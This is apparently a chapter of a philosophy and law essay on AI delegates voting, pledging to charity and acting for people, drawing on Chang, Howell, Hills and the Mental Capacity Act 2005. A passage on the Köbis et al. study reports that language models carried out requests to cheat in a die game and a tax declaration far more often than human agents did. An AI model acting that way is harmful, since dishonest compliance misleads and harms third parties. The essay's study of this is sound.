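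Hearing about other people's experiences may help those on the losing side of a vote accept the decision as fair, a willingness known as "losers' consent". In an experiment reported in *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had 181 people vote on policies about work, such as a higher minimum wage. All of them then faced decisions that went against their stated views. Participants who explored other people's recorded experiences of the issue found the decisions more legitimate and trusted them more. But these participants had cast their own votes and spent time listening to people who disagreed. Someone who only gets a notification that her AI delegate has lost a vote may see less reason to accept the result.

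#### Answering for a judgment

Suppose the town votes narrowly to demolish the hall where Marek rehearses, and he asks Ines why she voted for it. She could keep her vote secret, but to defend it she has only her delegate's explanation, which may mention parking and the cost of the roof. These reasons are sensible, but she never weighed them against Marek's need for a place to play.

Revel and Pénigaud note that language models can produce plausible reasons for almost any choice, which makes them poor at answering for the choices they have made. An official who misapplies a principle can be ashamed, because the principle is supposed to mean something to them. When a personal delegate votes, at least the person it represents can be ashamed. Ines can answer for letting it vote and for failing to check what it did, as she can for the promises it made in her name. But she can't give her reasons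 for valuing the hall less than the parking, because she never made that judgment.

Revel and Pénigaud also worry that people would stop contesting an AI's decisions if they thought it wiser than themselves. They would welcome AI systems that help people reflect and show them where they agree, as long as the results aren't binding. The statements on Habermolt could be useful in this way even if few users had checked them.

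#### Changing one's mind

Ines might start a campaign in favour of demolishing the hall, hear Marek describe what it means to his orchestra, and vote to keep it. Many defenders of deliberation value it mainly for changing minds in this way. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do most of the deliberating while the users are absent. A user might read the winning statement and reconsider, but the site cannot detect whether that happens.

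A perfect predictor doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the delegate correctly predicts that Ines would change her mind if she spoke to Marek, but she is busy and never does. She would disagree with a vote to keep the hall, but would have regretted a vote to demolish it if they had spoken. There is no single answer to how she would have voted, because it depends on what she would have heard first. Going through the campaign herself would settle the question, and she would bring what she learned about the orchestra to the next vote.

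### People who don't vote

AI delegates could do the most for people whose views aren't counted now. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, puts average turnout worldwide in 2024 at 61%. Turnout is usually much lower in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. In the Swiss city of Aarau, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents (about 12%) took part in 2023. If some residents don't vote because they work nights or struggle with websites, the money is spent without their views being counted.

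Small groups that vote repeatedly have a similar problem. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) studied voting rules that take past decisions into account so that minorities sometimes get their way. When members missed votes, some went longer without a decision they approved of, and influence became less equal. Artificial delegates trained on the absent members' preferences usually restored fairness to about its level under full attendance. Each delegate voted on behalf of only one person, whereas in liquid democracy people can pass their votes to someone who passes them on again, so one person may end up voting on behalf of many.

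A committee member at home with flu may be the best person for an AI delegate to represent. She wants to take part, has voted on dozens of similar questions, and will be back next week to object if the delegate misrepresented her.

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, built more than 50,000 AI personas from survey profiles of real voters and compared the personas' choices with the voters' own. The choices were 84.5% consistent in US national elections, which had two options. In Aarau, where residents chose among 33 projects, consistency was about 28% for a survey held before the vote and 6% for the vote itself.

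The overall results matched much better, with an average consistency of about 70% under two proportional counting rules. One of these, the method of equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Cheap projects can win with few supporters, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When 80% of the voters were missing, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. Much of the match therefore comes from the counting rule, so it is weak evidence that the personas represented anyone.

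The "abstainers" in this study had actually voted. To imitate low turnout, the researchers removed the ballots of voters whose survey answers suggested low engagement, trust or digital skills, and then let personas vote in their place. This let them compare the personas' choices with real ballots, which would be impossible with actual non-voters. But people who distrust the council and vote anyway may want different things from people who don't vote because they distrust it.

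Majumdar and colleagues say that their personas are not meant for people who abstain deliberately, and Pournaras grants that abstaining can send a powerful message. But the electoral register doesn't show whether someone boycotted the vote or missed the bus. If the delegate's task is to do what Ines would have done, and she would have stayed at home, a faithful delegate doesn't vote. The personas instead predict how people would have voted if they had taken part. That is appropriate for the woman with flu, but it gives a vote to someone who chose not to cast one.

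Deliberate abstention can also decide the outcome. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part, so opponents of repeal often stay at home. Suppose that out of every 100 eligible voters, 45 vote for repeal, 3 vote against, 30 opponents stay at home to boycott the vote, and 22 stay at home because they don't care. Turnout is 48%, so the law survives. If delegates instead vote for everyone who is absent, casting 30 votes against repeal for the boycotters and splitting the other 22 evenly, repeal wins by 56 to 44. The boycotters lose because their delegates represent their opinions correctly but ignore their decision to abstain. People who consider this result fairer than the boycott should argue for abolishing the turnout rule, which a country can do without giving anyone a delegate.

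Silence is ambiguous in online consultations too. No participant can read every opinion when thousands of people submit them, so platforms increasingly use models to predict the missing votes. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, warn that these predictions can amplify, suppress or reorder support for different opinions. Their data comes from four consultations with over 90,000 participants and a million votes, only about eleven votes each. Someone who skipped a statement because it was badly worded could be counted as supporting it. Because consultations are only advisory, platforms can avoid much of the harm by reporting cast votes separately from predicted ones.

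The obvious safeguard for binding votes is to let a delegate vote only for people who have asked it to. This respects people who abstain on purpose, but it may leave out many of those delegates were supposed to help, since someone too busy or discouraged to vote may not set up a delegate either.

### Letting a fund vote your shares

Many small investors hold shares through mutual funds, whose managers have long voted on their behalf, often knowing little about what they want. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that some large fund managers now let investors choose a voting policy, such as one that prioritizes environmental and social goals or one that follows religious guidelines. In a pilot by the fund company Vanguard, 2% of eligible investors chose one.

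The paper proposes AI representatives trained on each investor's stated preferences. For every proposal, the AI would estimate the probability that each investor supports it, and the fund would weight these probabilities by the money invested. If three investors hold £600, £300 and £100 in a fund, and the estimates are 20%, 90% and 50%, the weighted support is 0.12 + 0.27 + 0.05, or 44%. The fund could then cast 44% of its votes in favour, or follow the majority and cast all its votes against.

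Letting an AI vote an investor's shares seems much less troubling than letting one vote for a citizen in a general election. Shareholders' votes depend on how much they own, and many proposals matter to them mainly because they affect what their shares are worth. An investor who dislikes how a company is run can sell her shares, which is easier than leaving a country. Few people ask an investor why she voted for a particular auditor. If she invests through a fund, its managers already vote for her, so an AI that voted according to her views could give her more influence without taking over any decision she now makes herself.

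Fulay and colleagues also suggest that the AI could eventually predict how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge. For an investor who wants the best return, such a prediction is close to what she would pay an adviser for, and she loses little by not reasoning it through herself. But the paper warns that delegates could represent some groups less well, make investors even less involved, and leave it unclear who is responsible when a vote misrepresents them.

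But some shareholder votes are about what a company should do in the world, and investors may care about more than the result. Ines could let software vote on auditors for her for thirty years and still want to vote herself when the company proposes to sell surveillance equipment to a dictatorship.

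## Moral commitments made or kept by an AI

Voting against the surveillance sale would take Ines a minute, but some moral decisions bind a person for decades. Organisations such as Giving What We Can invite people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity until they retire. Suppose Ines earns £40,000 a year and has never signed such a pledge. She sponsors friends who run marathons, reads about malaria, and has told Marek twice that she ought to give something regularly. From this, her delegate estimates a 97% chance that she would sign the form if someone handed it to her.

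In one version of the story, the delegate signs for Ines, and £333 then leaves her account every month. In the other, she signs the form herself and tells the delegate to make the payments. In both versions, charities get about £4,000 a year from her.

### Signing and paying

The pledge seems to be Ines's if she signed it, and not if the delegate did. This seems true even though signing takes her one evening and software then carries out the pledge for thirty years, which can look like the bigger job because it costs all the money and does all the good.

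Suppose the bank mistakes the payments for fraud and blocks them. If Ines signed the pledge herself, she still has a commitment but is failing to keep it. She will ring the bank or pay by hand when she finds out. If the delegate signed and she has never heard of the pledge, she has nothing left to keep once the payments stop. She may well sign when she learns of it, but she will be making the commitment only then.

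The two versions also differ while the payments run smoothly. If Ines signed, she knows when she prices a new kitchen that a tenth of her income is not available for it. If she didn't sign, she pays the same tenth without having made the commitment, and just has less money than she expected, as if her taxes had gone up.

If the delegate signed for 1,000 people like Ines, its 3% error rate would mean that about 30 of them would be giving away a tenth of their income against their wishes. These errors are a good reason to forbid the practice, but they aren't the main problem. They don't explain what is missing for the other 970, who probably include Ines.

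Giving a tenth of her income to charity isn't always mechanical, though. If Ines gets a £3,000 bonus or inherits her aunt's flat, someone has to decide whether it counts as income, and someone has to choose the charities. With a standing order at the bank, Ines has to answer these questions herself. An AI delegate can answer them for her, and each time it does so without her guidance, it decides part of what she has committed to. Other commitments leave hardly anything to delegate. If Ines resolves to be more patient with her mother, software can't do that for her, whereas it can easily make her donations because the charity needs only the money.

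### Siding with a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt spent much of his career on what makes a desire or a commitment a person's own. In a 1971 article, he compared two drug addicts who both crave and take the drug. One hates his craving and does not want to act on it, while the other is glad to have it. Only the second identifies with the desire he acts on.

Ines wants to help strangers, and she also wants the kitchen. On Frankfurt's early view, the generous desire is fully hers if she wants it to guide her. A delegate can find both desires in her messages and see from her bank statements which one she usually acts on. It is harder for the delegate to tell which one she wants to guide her, because Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts would have identical bank statements.

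In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang considers whether committing could consist in endorsing a desire in this way. She objects that this makes commitments too inward-looking. A person who gives because she wants her own caring side to prevail is concerned with herself, whereas a commitment concerns something outside her, such as a partner or, in Ines's case, people with malaria. People can also stay committed when they have no desire to endorse. Chang mentions a middle-aged man who is committed to his morning calisthenics but has no wish to exercise. Ines may feel much the same about her pledge in its ninth year.

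Frankfurt later wrote about "volitional necessities", things that people can't help caring about. Perhaps Ines couldn't bring herself to refuse the form, and the delegate's 97% reflects this. If so, the delegate had detected something true and important about her before she signed anything. Chang, too, allows that people can commit themselves without deciding to, and discover it afterwards.

In the example, Ines has only told Marek that she ought to do something, and most people who say that haven't yet committed themselves to anything. If she had instead quietly given away about a tenth of her income for three years, and had come to treat it as settled, a delegate that signed the form would mostly be announcing a commitment she already had, though it would still be wrong to do so without asking her.

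### Making something a reason

Chang distinguishes promises, which need another person to take them up, from "internal" commitments, which a person can make alone. In her Hollywood example, a carefree bachelor has to resolve that a woman is "the one" before his wedding vows can mean what she wants them to mean. Without that resolution, he could still sincerely promise to love her and be bound by the promise, but it would ring hollow. A giving pledge may include a promise to the organisation that runs it. The internal commitment is Ines's own resolve to give, which she could have without a pledge form.

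Chang thinks an internal commitment can't be a belief, a desire or an intention. People can decide to commit themselves, but they can't simply decide to believe or want something. They can decide to intend something, but an intention doesn't give them a reason to act on it. Someone who intends to cut off his thumb at noon hasn't gained a reason to do it. Commitments do give people reasons. For example, once you commit yourself to Harry, his full hospital bedpan may give you a reason to empty it, even though it was previously the nurses' problem.

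She proposes that committing means willing something to be a reason, and compares this to inventing a word. If you stipulate that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", it means that for you because you said so. In the same way, Ines could make other people's need a special reason for her to give away a tenth of her income, beyond whatever reason everyone has to help.

Chang holds that we can add to our "given" reasons, the ones we have regardless of our will, only where they "run out". This happens when neither option has more reason behind it and the two aren't exactly equal, or when one option is better but by no definite amount. In the second case, a commitment can narrow the gap but never reverse it. Chang imagines a cancer researcher on the verge of a vaccine who would lose her chance of a breakthrough if she gave Harry a kidney. She still has most reason to keep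 the kidney, however committed she is to him.

Suppose Ines could give £4,000 a year to charity or use the money to work fewer hours and look after her father. If her given reasons don't settle the choice, then until she commits herself there is no fact about which option her reasons favour. An AI delegate could read everything she has written, weigh it perfectly, and find only that both options are open to her.

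The delegate could still correctly predict that Ines would sign, since her temperament or a persuasive friend may make her behaviour predictable even where her reasons don't settle whether she should sign. Of a hundred exact copies of Ines, 97 might sign and three might not. On Chang's view, those three may be just as rational as the rest, and nothing in their shared past implies that they should have signed. If the delegate signs because it believes her values require it, it is mistaken about her values even though it is right about what she would do.

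Chang also argues that nobody can create such a reason for someone else. If you could stipulate that Harry's need is no reason for me to give him a kidney, while I stipulated that it is, I would both have the reason and not have it. This argument is weaker against a delegate, because Ines could avoid the contradiction by appointing one whose stipulations counted only where she had made none. Chang's description of committing as putting one's own agency behind a reason supports the same conclusion better, since a delegate who puts £333 a month behind a reason still can't put Ines's agency behind it.

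### If Chang is wrong

Many philosophers will doubt that anyone can create a reason by willing it, and Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious. Her account could be wrong in more than one way, each with different consequences for the delegate.

Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, agrees with Chang that the will creates the reason but finds Chang's account incomplete. Suppose Ines skips the March payment to go skiing. On Chang's account, Ines's commitment lasts only as long as she keeps willing it, so she may have broken the pledge or may have dropped it. Schaab argues that Chang can't explain the difference, and that a reason Ines could never fail to act on wouldn't guide her. Chang might reply that people often act against what they still will, but it is hard to say what would show that Ines still willed the commitment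 when she went skiing.

Schaab's solution is to treat committing oneself as holding oneself accountable. Ines makes a demand on herself and accepts it, much as someone accepts a promise from another person. Until she releases herself, skipping the March payment is a failure, and it makes sense for her to feel guilty. A delegate's signature doesn't commit her on this account either, because she has neither made the demand nor accepted it. She would therefore have little reason to feel guilty about skipping a payment.

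Chang would be more radically wrong if commitments only recognise reasons that already exist. Perhaps people who earn £40,000 a year ought to give away a tenth of it. The delegate could then discover this obligation before Ines signed, and might do so sooner than she did. But the obligation would not be a commitment. If Marek earns the same, he ought to give a tenth too, but that doesn't mean he has already pledged it. Even if commitments are beliefs or intentions, Ines still has to form them.

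So the delegate can't make the commitment for her on any of these views, but the views differ on whether it has anything to teach her. If her reasons have run out, even a perfectly wise adviser could tell her only that the choice is hers. But if she ought to give, the adviser could tell her so, and she might do well to listen.

### An app with reliable moral answers

Suppose Ines asks the delegate whether to take the pledge, it says yes, and she signs because it said so. She made the decision, so the commitment is hers, but many philosophers would think she decided in the wrong way.

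In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) says he happily relies on Google Maps to find his way around New York. He then imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions just as dependably. He assumes that there are moral truths and that people can learn them by relying on someone who knows them, but he still thinks something is wrong with using the app and asks what it is.

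Howell's typical user is Gary the Googler, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own judgment. He consults the app on every moral question and does what it says. Howell doesn't blame him for this, because someone who can't work out the answer often ought to ask. Gary even has a virtue, since he cares about getting these things right. But his belief that he should give to charity doesn't come from generosity, and it may have little connection with his feelings, motivation or other views. He might feel only loss when he gives, or have no inclination to give at all. He couldn't explain the belief except by pointing to the app, and he wouldn't notice if it conflicted with his other views.

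Gary lacks what Howell calls "subjective integration", meaning that a person's beliefs, feelings, intuitions and motives support each other. Google Maps users don't need anything similar, because someone who knows the way to Boston only because the app told them is no worse a person for it.

Howell extends the argument to people who rely on their own past or future beliefs. He argues that a man with amnesia who learns that his wife is called Lanie should simply believe it, but a man with "moral amnesia" who learns that he used to think abortion wrong shouldn't just take up the belief again. Howell says the same about learning what one will believe in future, and a delegate that tells Ines she would come to favour the pledge gives her this kind of information. Even if the delegate is right, her feelings and other views don't yet support the belief as they would if she had reached it herself.

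Howell does think it better to rely on an adviser who applies one's own values, as a priest might for a parishioner who shares his faith but can't see what it implies. By this standard, a delegate modelled on Ines is a better adviser than an app that ignores what she cares about, but it is also more likely to repeat her mistakes. If she has always underrated distant suffering, a model fitted to her data may do the same.

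### Knowing why

In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) locates the problem in what the user understands. She distinguishes knowing that something is right from understanding why, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and supply the reasons when given the conclusion. They can also do the last two in similar new cases.

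Ines is bound to face such new cases. She might lose her job or have a child, or Marek might ask her for a loan that would leave her unable to pay the tenth that year. She can work out which of these should make a difference if she understands why she pledged, but if she knows only that the delegate recommended it, she has to ask again each time.

Hills also thinks that understanding matters to an action's moral worth. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who gives it only because someone told him it was right. He does the right thing, perhaps with good motives, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right, so she denies that his action has moral worth.

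Howell replies with the example of Unsophisticated Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels as she should, but is bad at explaining herself and leaves that to others. She fails most of Hills's tests, yet she is admirable in a way that Gary is not. Hills answers that a belief acquired from someone else can fit with everything a person thinks, while a moral intuition can be as isolated as Gary's beliefs. A person might first accept that it is right to help the needy and develop the appropriate feelings later.

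Hills seems right about this, and it matters for the pledge because Ines, if she signs on the delegate's advice, will have thirty years to make sense of what she has done. She might visit a clinic, argue with Marek about it, and end up with reasons of her own. Howell could accept all of that, because on his definition she no longer defers once her own reasons sustain the belief.

### In defence of asking

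In *In defense of moral testimony*, Sliwa (2012) argues that the suspicion rests on strange examples. In one, a man sees a drowning child and calls a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit. She thinks this disturbs us because he needed to ask. People often take moral advice in ordinary life, and nobody minds. For example, a couple planning their wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents, or a journalist leaving for a war zone asks whether keeping the details from her family would be lying.

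Sliwa gives two reasons for relying on a friend in such cases. The friend may be less biased, because the couple stand to gain if the answer is yes. The friend may also be better at the particular judgment, as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a novice misses. Both reasons could apply to Ines. She would like to keep her £4,000, and she may suspect that this makes the arguments for keeping it seem stronger to her. A delegate with no stake in the money could correct for that, though one supplied by a company that earned a fee on donations would have its own bias.

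David Enoch gives a different defence of relying on others' moral judgment. He accepts that there is something "fishy" about it, a word *A plea for moral deference* quotes from his 2014 paper, but argues that we sometimes ought to do it. If I know that your moral judgment is more reliable than mine and I follow mine anyway, I expose other people to a greater risk that I will wrong them, and wanting to work things out for myself is a poor excuse for that. The people who would go without help if Ines reasoned badly might reasonably care more about whether she gives than about how well her beliefs fit together.

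This argument is strong when there is a right answer and someone else is more likely to know it. It supports asking the delegate for advice, and perhaps following it, but it doesn't support letting the delegate sign without asking, because Ines can't rely on advice she never received. And where her given reasons don't settle the choice, there is no right answer for any adviser to know.

### What people ask machines to do

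The delegate that only makes payments seems to raise fewer problems, because Ines has already decided. But she still has to tell it what to do, and people may ask a machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so anyone who always reported sixes earned 60 cents.

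In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to report for them. The instructions took one of three forms.

| How participants reported | What they did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Entered each number | 95% |
| By rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
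| By training data | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| By a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 596 of the 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the harm cheating does to a person's self-image. People who type "six" after seeing a two know that they have lied, but they can avoid typing the lie themselves by turning a dial towards profit and letting the program report a false number.

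The 15% includes only people who set the dial all the way to accuracy, and anyone who moved it even one notch counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured how much people inflated the rolls. The sums were tiny, and nobody in particular lost the money, which may have made cheating easier to excuse.

These results are a problem for a delegate that relies on a record of what people do unaided. In such a record, 95 people out of 100 would be honest, so a delegate that learned from it would report honestly for nearly all of them. Yet when similar people could set a goal for the program, only about 15 in 100 asked for complete honesty. As with Sen's garden chair, how a choice comes about changes what people choose. The experiment compared different people, so it can't show how any one of them would have changed. It also doesn't show that the dial revealed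 what they really wanted. They may have wanted to get the money and not to be liars, and the dial made it easier to have both.

A delegate that copies the honest record might therefore serve people better than their own instructions would. For Ines's pledge, the safest course is to make the instructions hard to fudge. "Pay a tenth of my salary on the day it arrives" leaves her little room for excuses. "Give generously, but be sensible about my finances" is much more like the dial, because it lets the delegate leave out the bonus and round down in expensive months while Ines could go on thinking of herself as someone who gives a tenth. Precise wording may not be enough, since even explicit rules produced more cheating than reporting in person, which the researchers hadn't expected.

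The harm may also be less specific to machines than the results with the dial suggest. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language, and about a quarter of them asked for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from an AI than from a human. When the task was to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people told AI agents to declare slightly less than they told human agents to declare (82.9% against 85.0%).

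The agents differed far more in how they handled a dishonest request. When asked to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die game. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and adding a flat prohibition to the end of the request stopped most of the cheating. Still, if Ines had asked a human bookkeeper to "forget" the bonus, the bookkeeper might have shown disapproval, and that could have been enough to make her reconsider.

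### After twenty years of payments

Suppose Ines signed at 35 and is now 55, and her delegate has made all 240 payments. For Chang, a commitment is an ongoing state as well as an event, and a good test of whether it has lasted is how things seem to the person. If other people's need no longer seems to give Ines any special reason to give her money away, she may have lost the commitment years ago. Her bank statements would look the same either way, and she might not have noticed the change.

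Ines might not have noticed even if she had paid by hand, because people often repeat habits without thinking. People make pledges partly to avoid reopening the question, and a commitment that needed a fresh decision every month would hardly be a commitment. Automatic payments can also protect a commitment from moods that Ines herself would disown, like the one that led her to go skiing in March.

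An AI delegate might keep a person's pledge more exactly than she would, but it gives her fewer occasions than a standing order does to ask whether she still means it. If someone who has pledged 10% of her salary gets a raise from £40,000 to £52,000 and her bank keeps sending £333 a month, she is giving less than 8%, and at some point she has to notice and decide what to do. An AI delegate raises the payment to £433 for her, and if a charity closes, it finds another.

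Delegating the pledge to an AI also changes how Ines can abandon it. Many people abandon commitments by neglecting them. They miss a month, feel guilty, miss another, and then either resume or admit that it is over. In Schaab's terms, they fail to do what they demand of themselves before deciding whether to release themselves from it. If the AI never misses a month, Ines has to cancel her pledge outright, which is more honest but harder for someone who isn't sure. Perhaps for this reason, 74% of the participants in the later studies by Köbis and colleagues said, after both doing the task and delegating it, that they would rather do it themselves in future.

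One remedy is for the delegate to tell Ines every January how much she gave and where the money went, and ask whether she wants to continue. If she doesn't answer, it should probably keep paying, because she committed herself for her whole working life and the charities have made plans. But it shouldn't record her silence as a renewal or answer for her. If it renewed the pledge each year for twenty years, each time on a new prediction that was 97% likely to be right, and its errors were independent, the chance that she would have said yes every time would be about 54% (0.97²⁰).

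She might also say no. Her father may need care that she can't otherwise afford, or she may have come to think that she was wrong about charity all along. Chang points out that leaving a commitment can still cause problems because other people have come to rely on it, so Ines may owe the charities some notice. She wouldn't owe them an apology for the previous twenty years, because she gave them everything she had said she would. The delegate could make the last payment as it had made all the others.

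## Decisions the law lets no one make for another person

Suppose that Ines is still giving to charity at 75 when a stroke leaves her unable to manage her affairs. Years earlier, she gave her niece a lasting power of attorney, a document that appoints someone to decide for you if you no longer can. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, would let her niece keep giving reasonable sums to any charity that Ines supported or might have been expected to support. Her niece could also buy Marek a birthday present. But she couldn't vote or marry on Ines's behalf, even if she knew exactly what Ines wanted.

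The Mental Capacity Act presumes that people can make their own decisions. They lack capacity for a particular decision only if a problem with the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Someone else may then decide in their best interests, and must consider the wishes, feelings, beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision. According to Cardiff University's guide to the Act, the Supreme Court holds that the purpose is to consider the matter from the person's point of view.

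A good digital twin of Ines might therefore help her niece. For some research, the Act even makes a prediction decisive. Researchers who want to study someone who can't consent must ask a relative or another suitable person what the participant would have wanted. If the person they ask says the participant would probably have refused, the researchers must leave the participant out. But software can't take the niece's place, because an attorney must be an adult or, for property and finances alone, a trust corporation. The same rule applies to a deputy, whom the Court of Protection can appoint for someone without an attorney.

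How much these people may decide varies.

| Decision for someone who lacks capacity | Attorney | Deputy | Court of Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying an ordinary birthday present | Yes | If the court allows it | Yes |
| Consenting to an operation | If the document covers health | If the court allows it | Yes |
| Refusing life-sustaining treatment | If the document expressly allows it | No | Yes |
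| Making a will | No | No | Yes |
| Marrying or voting | No | No | No |

The bottom row stands for a longer list. Section 27 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* now covers:

- consent to marriage or a civil partnership
- consent to sexual relations
- consent to a divorce, or to the dissolution of a civil partnership, on the basis of two years' separation
- consent to an agency placing a child for adoption, and to an adoption order
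- parental responsibilities, except those concerning the child's property
- consent under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Acts of 1990 and 2008

The reference to the 2008 Act dates from April 2009. The item on divorce has little use today because couples in England and Wales no longer divorce on that basis. Some rules on special education override the item on parental responsibilities. Section 29 adds voting in a referendum or an election for public office. It doesn't mention votes at company meetings, so someone who managed Ines's investments could presumably vote her shares.

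### However well they know her

Suppose Ines and her partner Tomas had booked a register office for June, and she had her stroke in May. She had already written her vows and told all her friends, so nobody could reasonably doubt that she would have consented. Even so, neither her niece nor a judge can consent to the marriage for her.

Relatives who arrange such a wedding may commit a crime. *A Local Authority v AC & Ors (Consent to Marriage)* (Hayden, 2026) describes a 20-year-old woman with a moderate learning disability who went through an Islamic marriage ceremony in Pakistan. Her family says that she and the man were attracted to each other and quickly wanted to marry, and her mother says she believed her daughter could make that decision. Her mother, her grandmother and a family friend are charged with forced marriage. The woman's capacity is central to the trial because, if a bride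 lacks capacity, the prosecution doesn't have to prove threats or coercion, and anything done to bring the marriage about can be enough.

Good intentions don't make up for a lack of consent to marriage. In the Court of Protection's *XCC v AA* (2012), the judge found that the parents of a disabled woman were devoted to her, and accepted that in their culture parents had a duty to find her a husband who could provide for her when they no longer could. But according to 39 Essex Chambers' *XCC v AA & Others*, the High Court can refuse to recognise a marriage when one of the parties was unable to consent.

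The official *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* says these decisions are excluded either because they are "so personal to the individual concerned" or because other legislation governs them. The second reason explains why the Act also excludes compulsory psychiatric treatment, which has its own statute. For marriage and sex, the main remaining reason is that they are so personal. That needs explaining, because having a leg amputated is personal too, and the Act lets other people consent to it.

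### Acts that Germans and Americans must do themselves

German law has similar prohibitions, which apply to people with full capacity. Under section 1311 of the German Civil Code, a couple must declare in person, and in each other's presence, that they want to marry. (The couple in Zwolle appeared in person but failed because of what they left unsaid.) Section 2064 requires people to make their wills in person, and section 2065 stops them from letting someone else decide whether a bequest takes effect, who receives it or what it consists of.

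Section 2065 of the German Civil Code would stop a pianist from leaving her piano to whichever pupil her digital twin chooses. She might argue that she made the decision herself by choosing that rule, but the twin would be making the choice she had left open. German courts do let another person identify the recipient from criteria the deceased set, so she could leave the piano to the pupil who wins a certain competition, because the winner is a fact that someone can look up. She could also have ChatGPT draft the will, provided that she decided its contents, copied it out by hand and signed it.

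American law has a general rule for acts that can't be delegated. Under section 3.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law of agency, an agent who performs such an act hasn't performed it for the principal. In Austin's terms, the act misfires. The section doesn't list these acts or explain what they have in common.

Section 318 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts gives a reason for requiring a particular person to act, though it covers performing a promise rather than making one. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a particular person must perform a promise only as far as the recipient has a substantial interest in having that person perform or control it. Someone who commissions a portrait from a famous painter can therefore refuse one by her assistant, but someone who orders a ton of gravel usually can't insist on a particular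 driver. Battisti made a similar distinction between mowing a partner's lawn and consoling her.

This bar exists for the recipient's benefit, so the recipient can waive it. The sitter, for example, may accept the assistant instead. But Tomas can't agree to treat it as a wedding if Ines's niece says yes for her, even if he would be delighted to hear it.

### Proxies at weddings and elections

Some legal systems let a stand-in speak the words at a wedding. In Montana, a person who can't attend may authorise a proxy in writing, and the officiant must be satisfied that the absent person has consented. Montana also allows some weddings with both spouses absent, which helps soldiers serving abroad. The proxy only conveys the absent person's decision about whether to marry and whom.

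Catholic canon law is even stricter. Under canon 1105, the absent person must give a mandate to marry one specific person, and the proxy must carry it out personally. If the absent person revokes the mandate or loses their reason before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid, even if neither the proxy nor the other spouse knew. A mandate that Ines signed in April would be useless in June if she had lost her reason in the stroke.

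Ordinary agency law protects people who act in good faith much more than canon law does for weddings by proxy. Suppose Ines's niece sells Ines's car under a registered power of attorney that turns out never to have been valid. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a buyer who didn't know this can keep the car. The buyer needed only the car, whereas a wedding by proxy requires that the absent spouse's decision still stand at the moment of the wedding.

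Proxy voting in the UK is harder to classify. A voter who can't get to the polling station can appoint someone to vote in their place. The proxy is a messenger if the voter names a candidate, but a representative if the voter trusts the proxy's judgment and lets them choose. The proxy marks the ballot alone, so nobody can check whether the proxy followed an instruction or tell from the ballot whether there was one.

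The law requires a proxy marriage to reflect the person's own decision, but it relies on trust that a proxy vote does. Even so, a proxy voter must be someone entitled to vote, which excludes software, and can vote on behalf of only a few people.

### If the delegate were perfect

The bars might exist to protect people. A relative who could consent to a marriage for someone might sell the consent or sincerely misjudge what the person wanted. Or the act may consist in the person's own decision, so that no one else's decision, however good, could take its place. To separate these explanations, suppose that Ines's AI delegate always knows what she would choose and is loyal only to her. She would need no protection from it. A court might still want a general bar because it couldn't tell this delegate from worse ones, but that would be a reason to test delegates and license the good ones.

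Consent to sex is the clearest case. If a man has sex with his sleeping wife because her delegate correctly predicted that she would have agreed, he has still raped her, because she didn't agree.

Marriage seems to be similar, although protecting people from exploitation is some reason for the ban here. An English marriage normally cancels the spouses' earlier wills and gives each a claim on the other's property, which could tempt a fortune hunter. But making someone's will offers much the same temptation, and the Act deals with that by letting only the court do it, not attorneys or deputies. If protection were the only concern, the Act could let the court approve marriages too.

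The court may also decide where Ines lives and whom she sees, and she would have to live with any mistakes every day. This weakens a defence that a supporter of the protection theory might offer, that a bad will does her no harm while she is alive, whereas she would have to live in a bad marriage. The Code adds that the exclusions don't prevent action to protect a vulnerable person from abuse, so it treats protection as a separate matter. The courts also don't consider whether a marriage would be good for the person. In *Sheffield City Council v E*, as described by the law firm Wrigleys, the court considered only whether a woman had the capacity to marry anybody at all.

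Marriage may differ from the decisions others can make for Ines because it is optional. She has to live somewhere, and her house must go to someone when she dies, so these questions will be settled somehow even if nobody decides them for her. The court could make a will leaving Tomas the house and decide that Ines should live there with him. That would give him much of the practical benefit of a marriage without pretending that she had chosen to be his wife.

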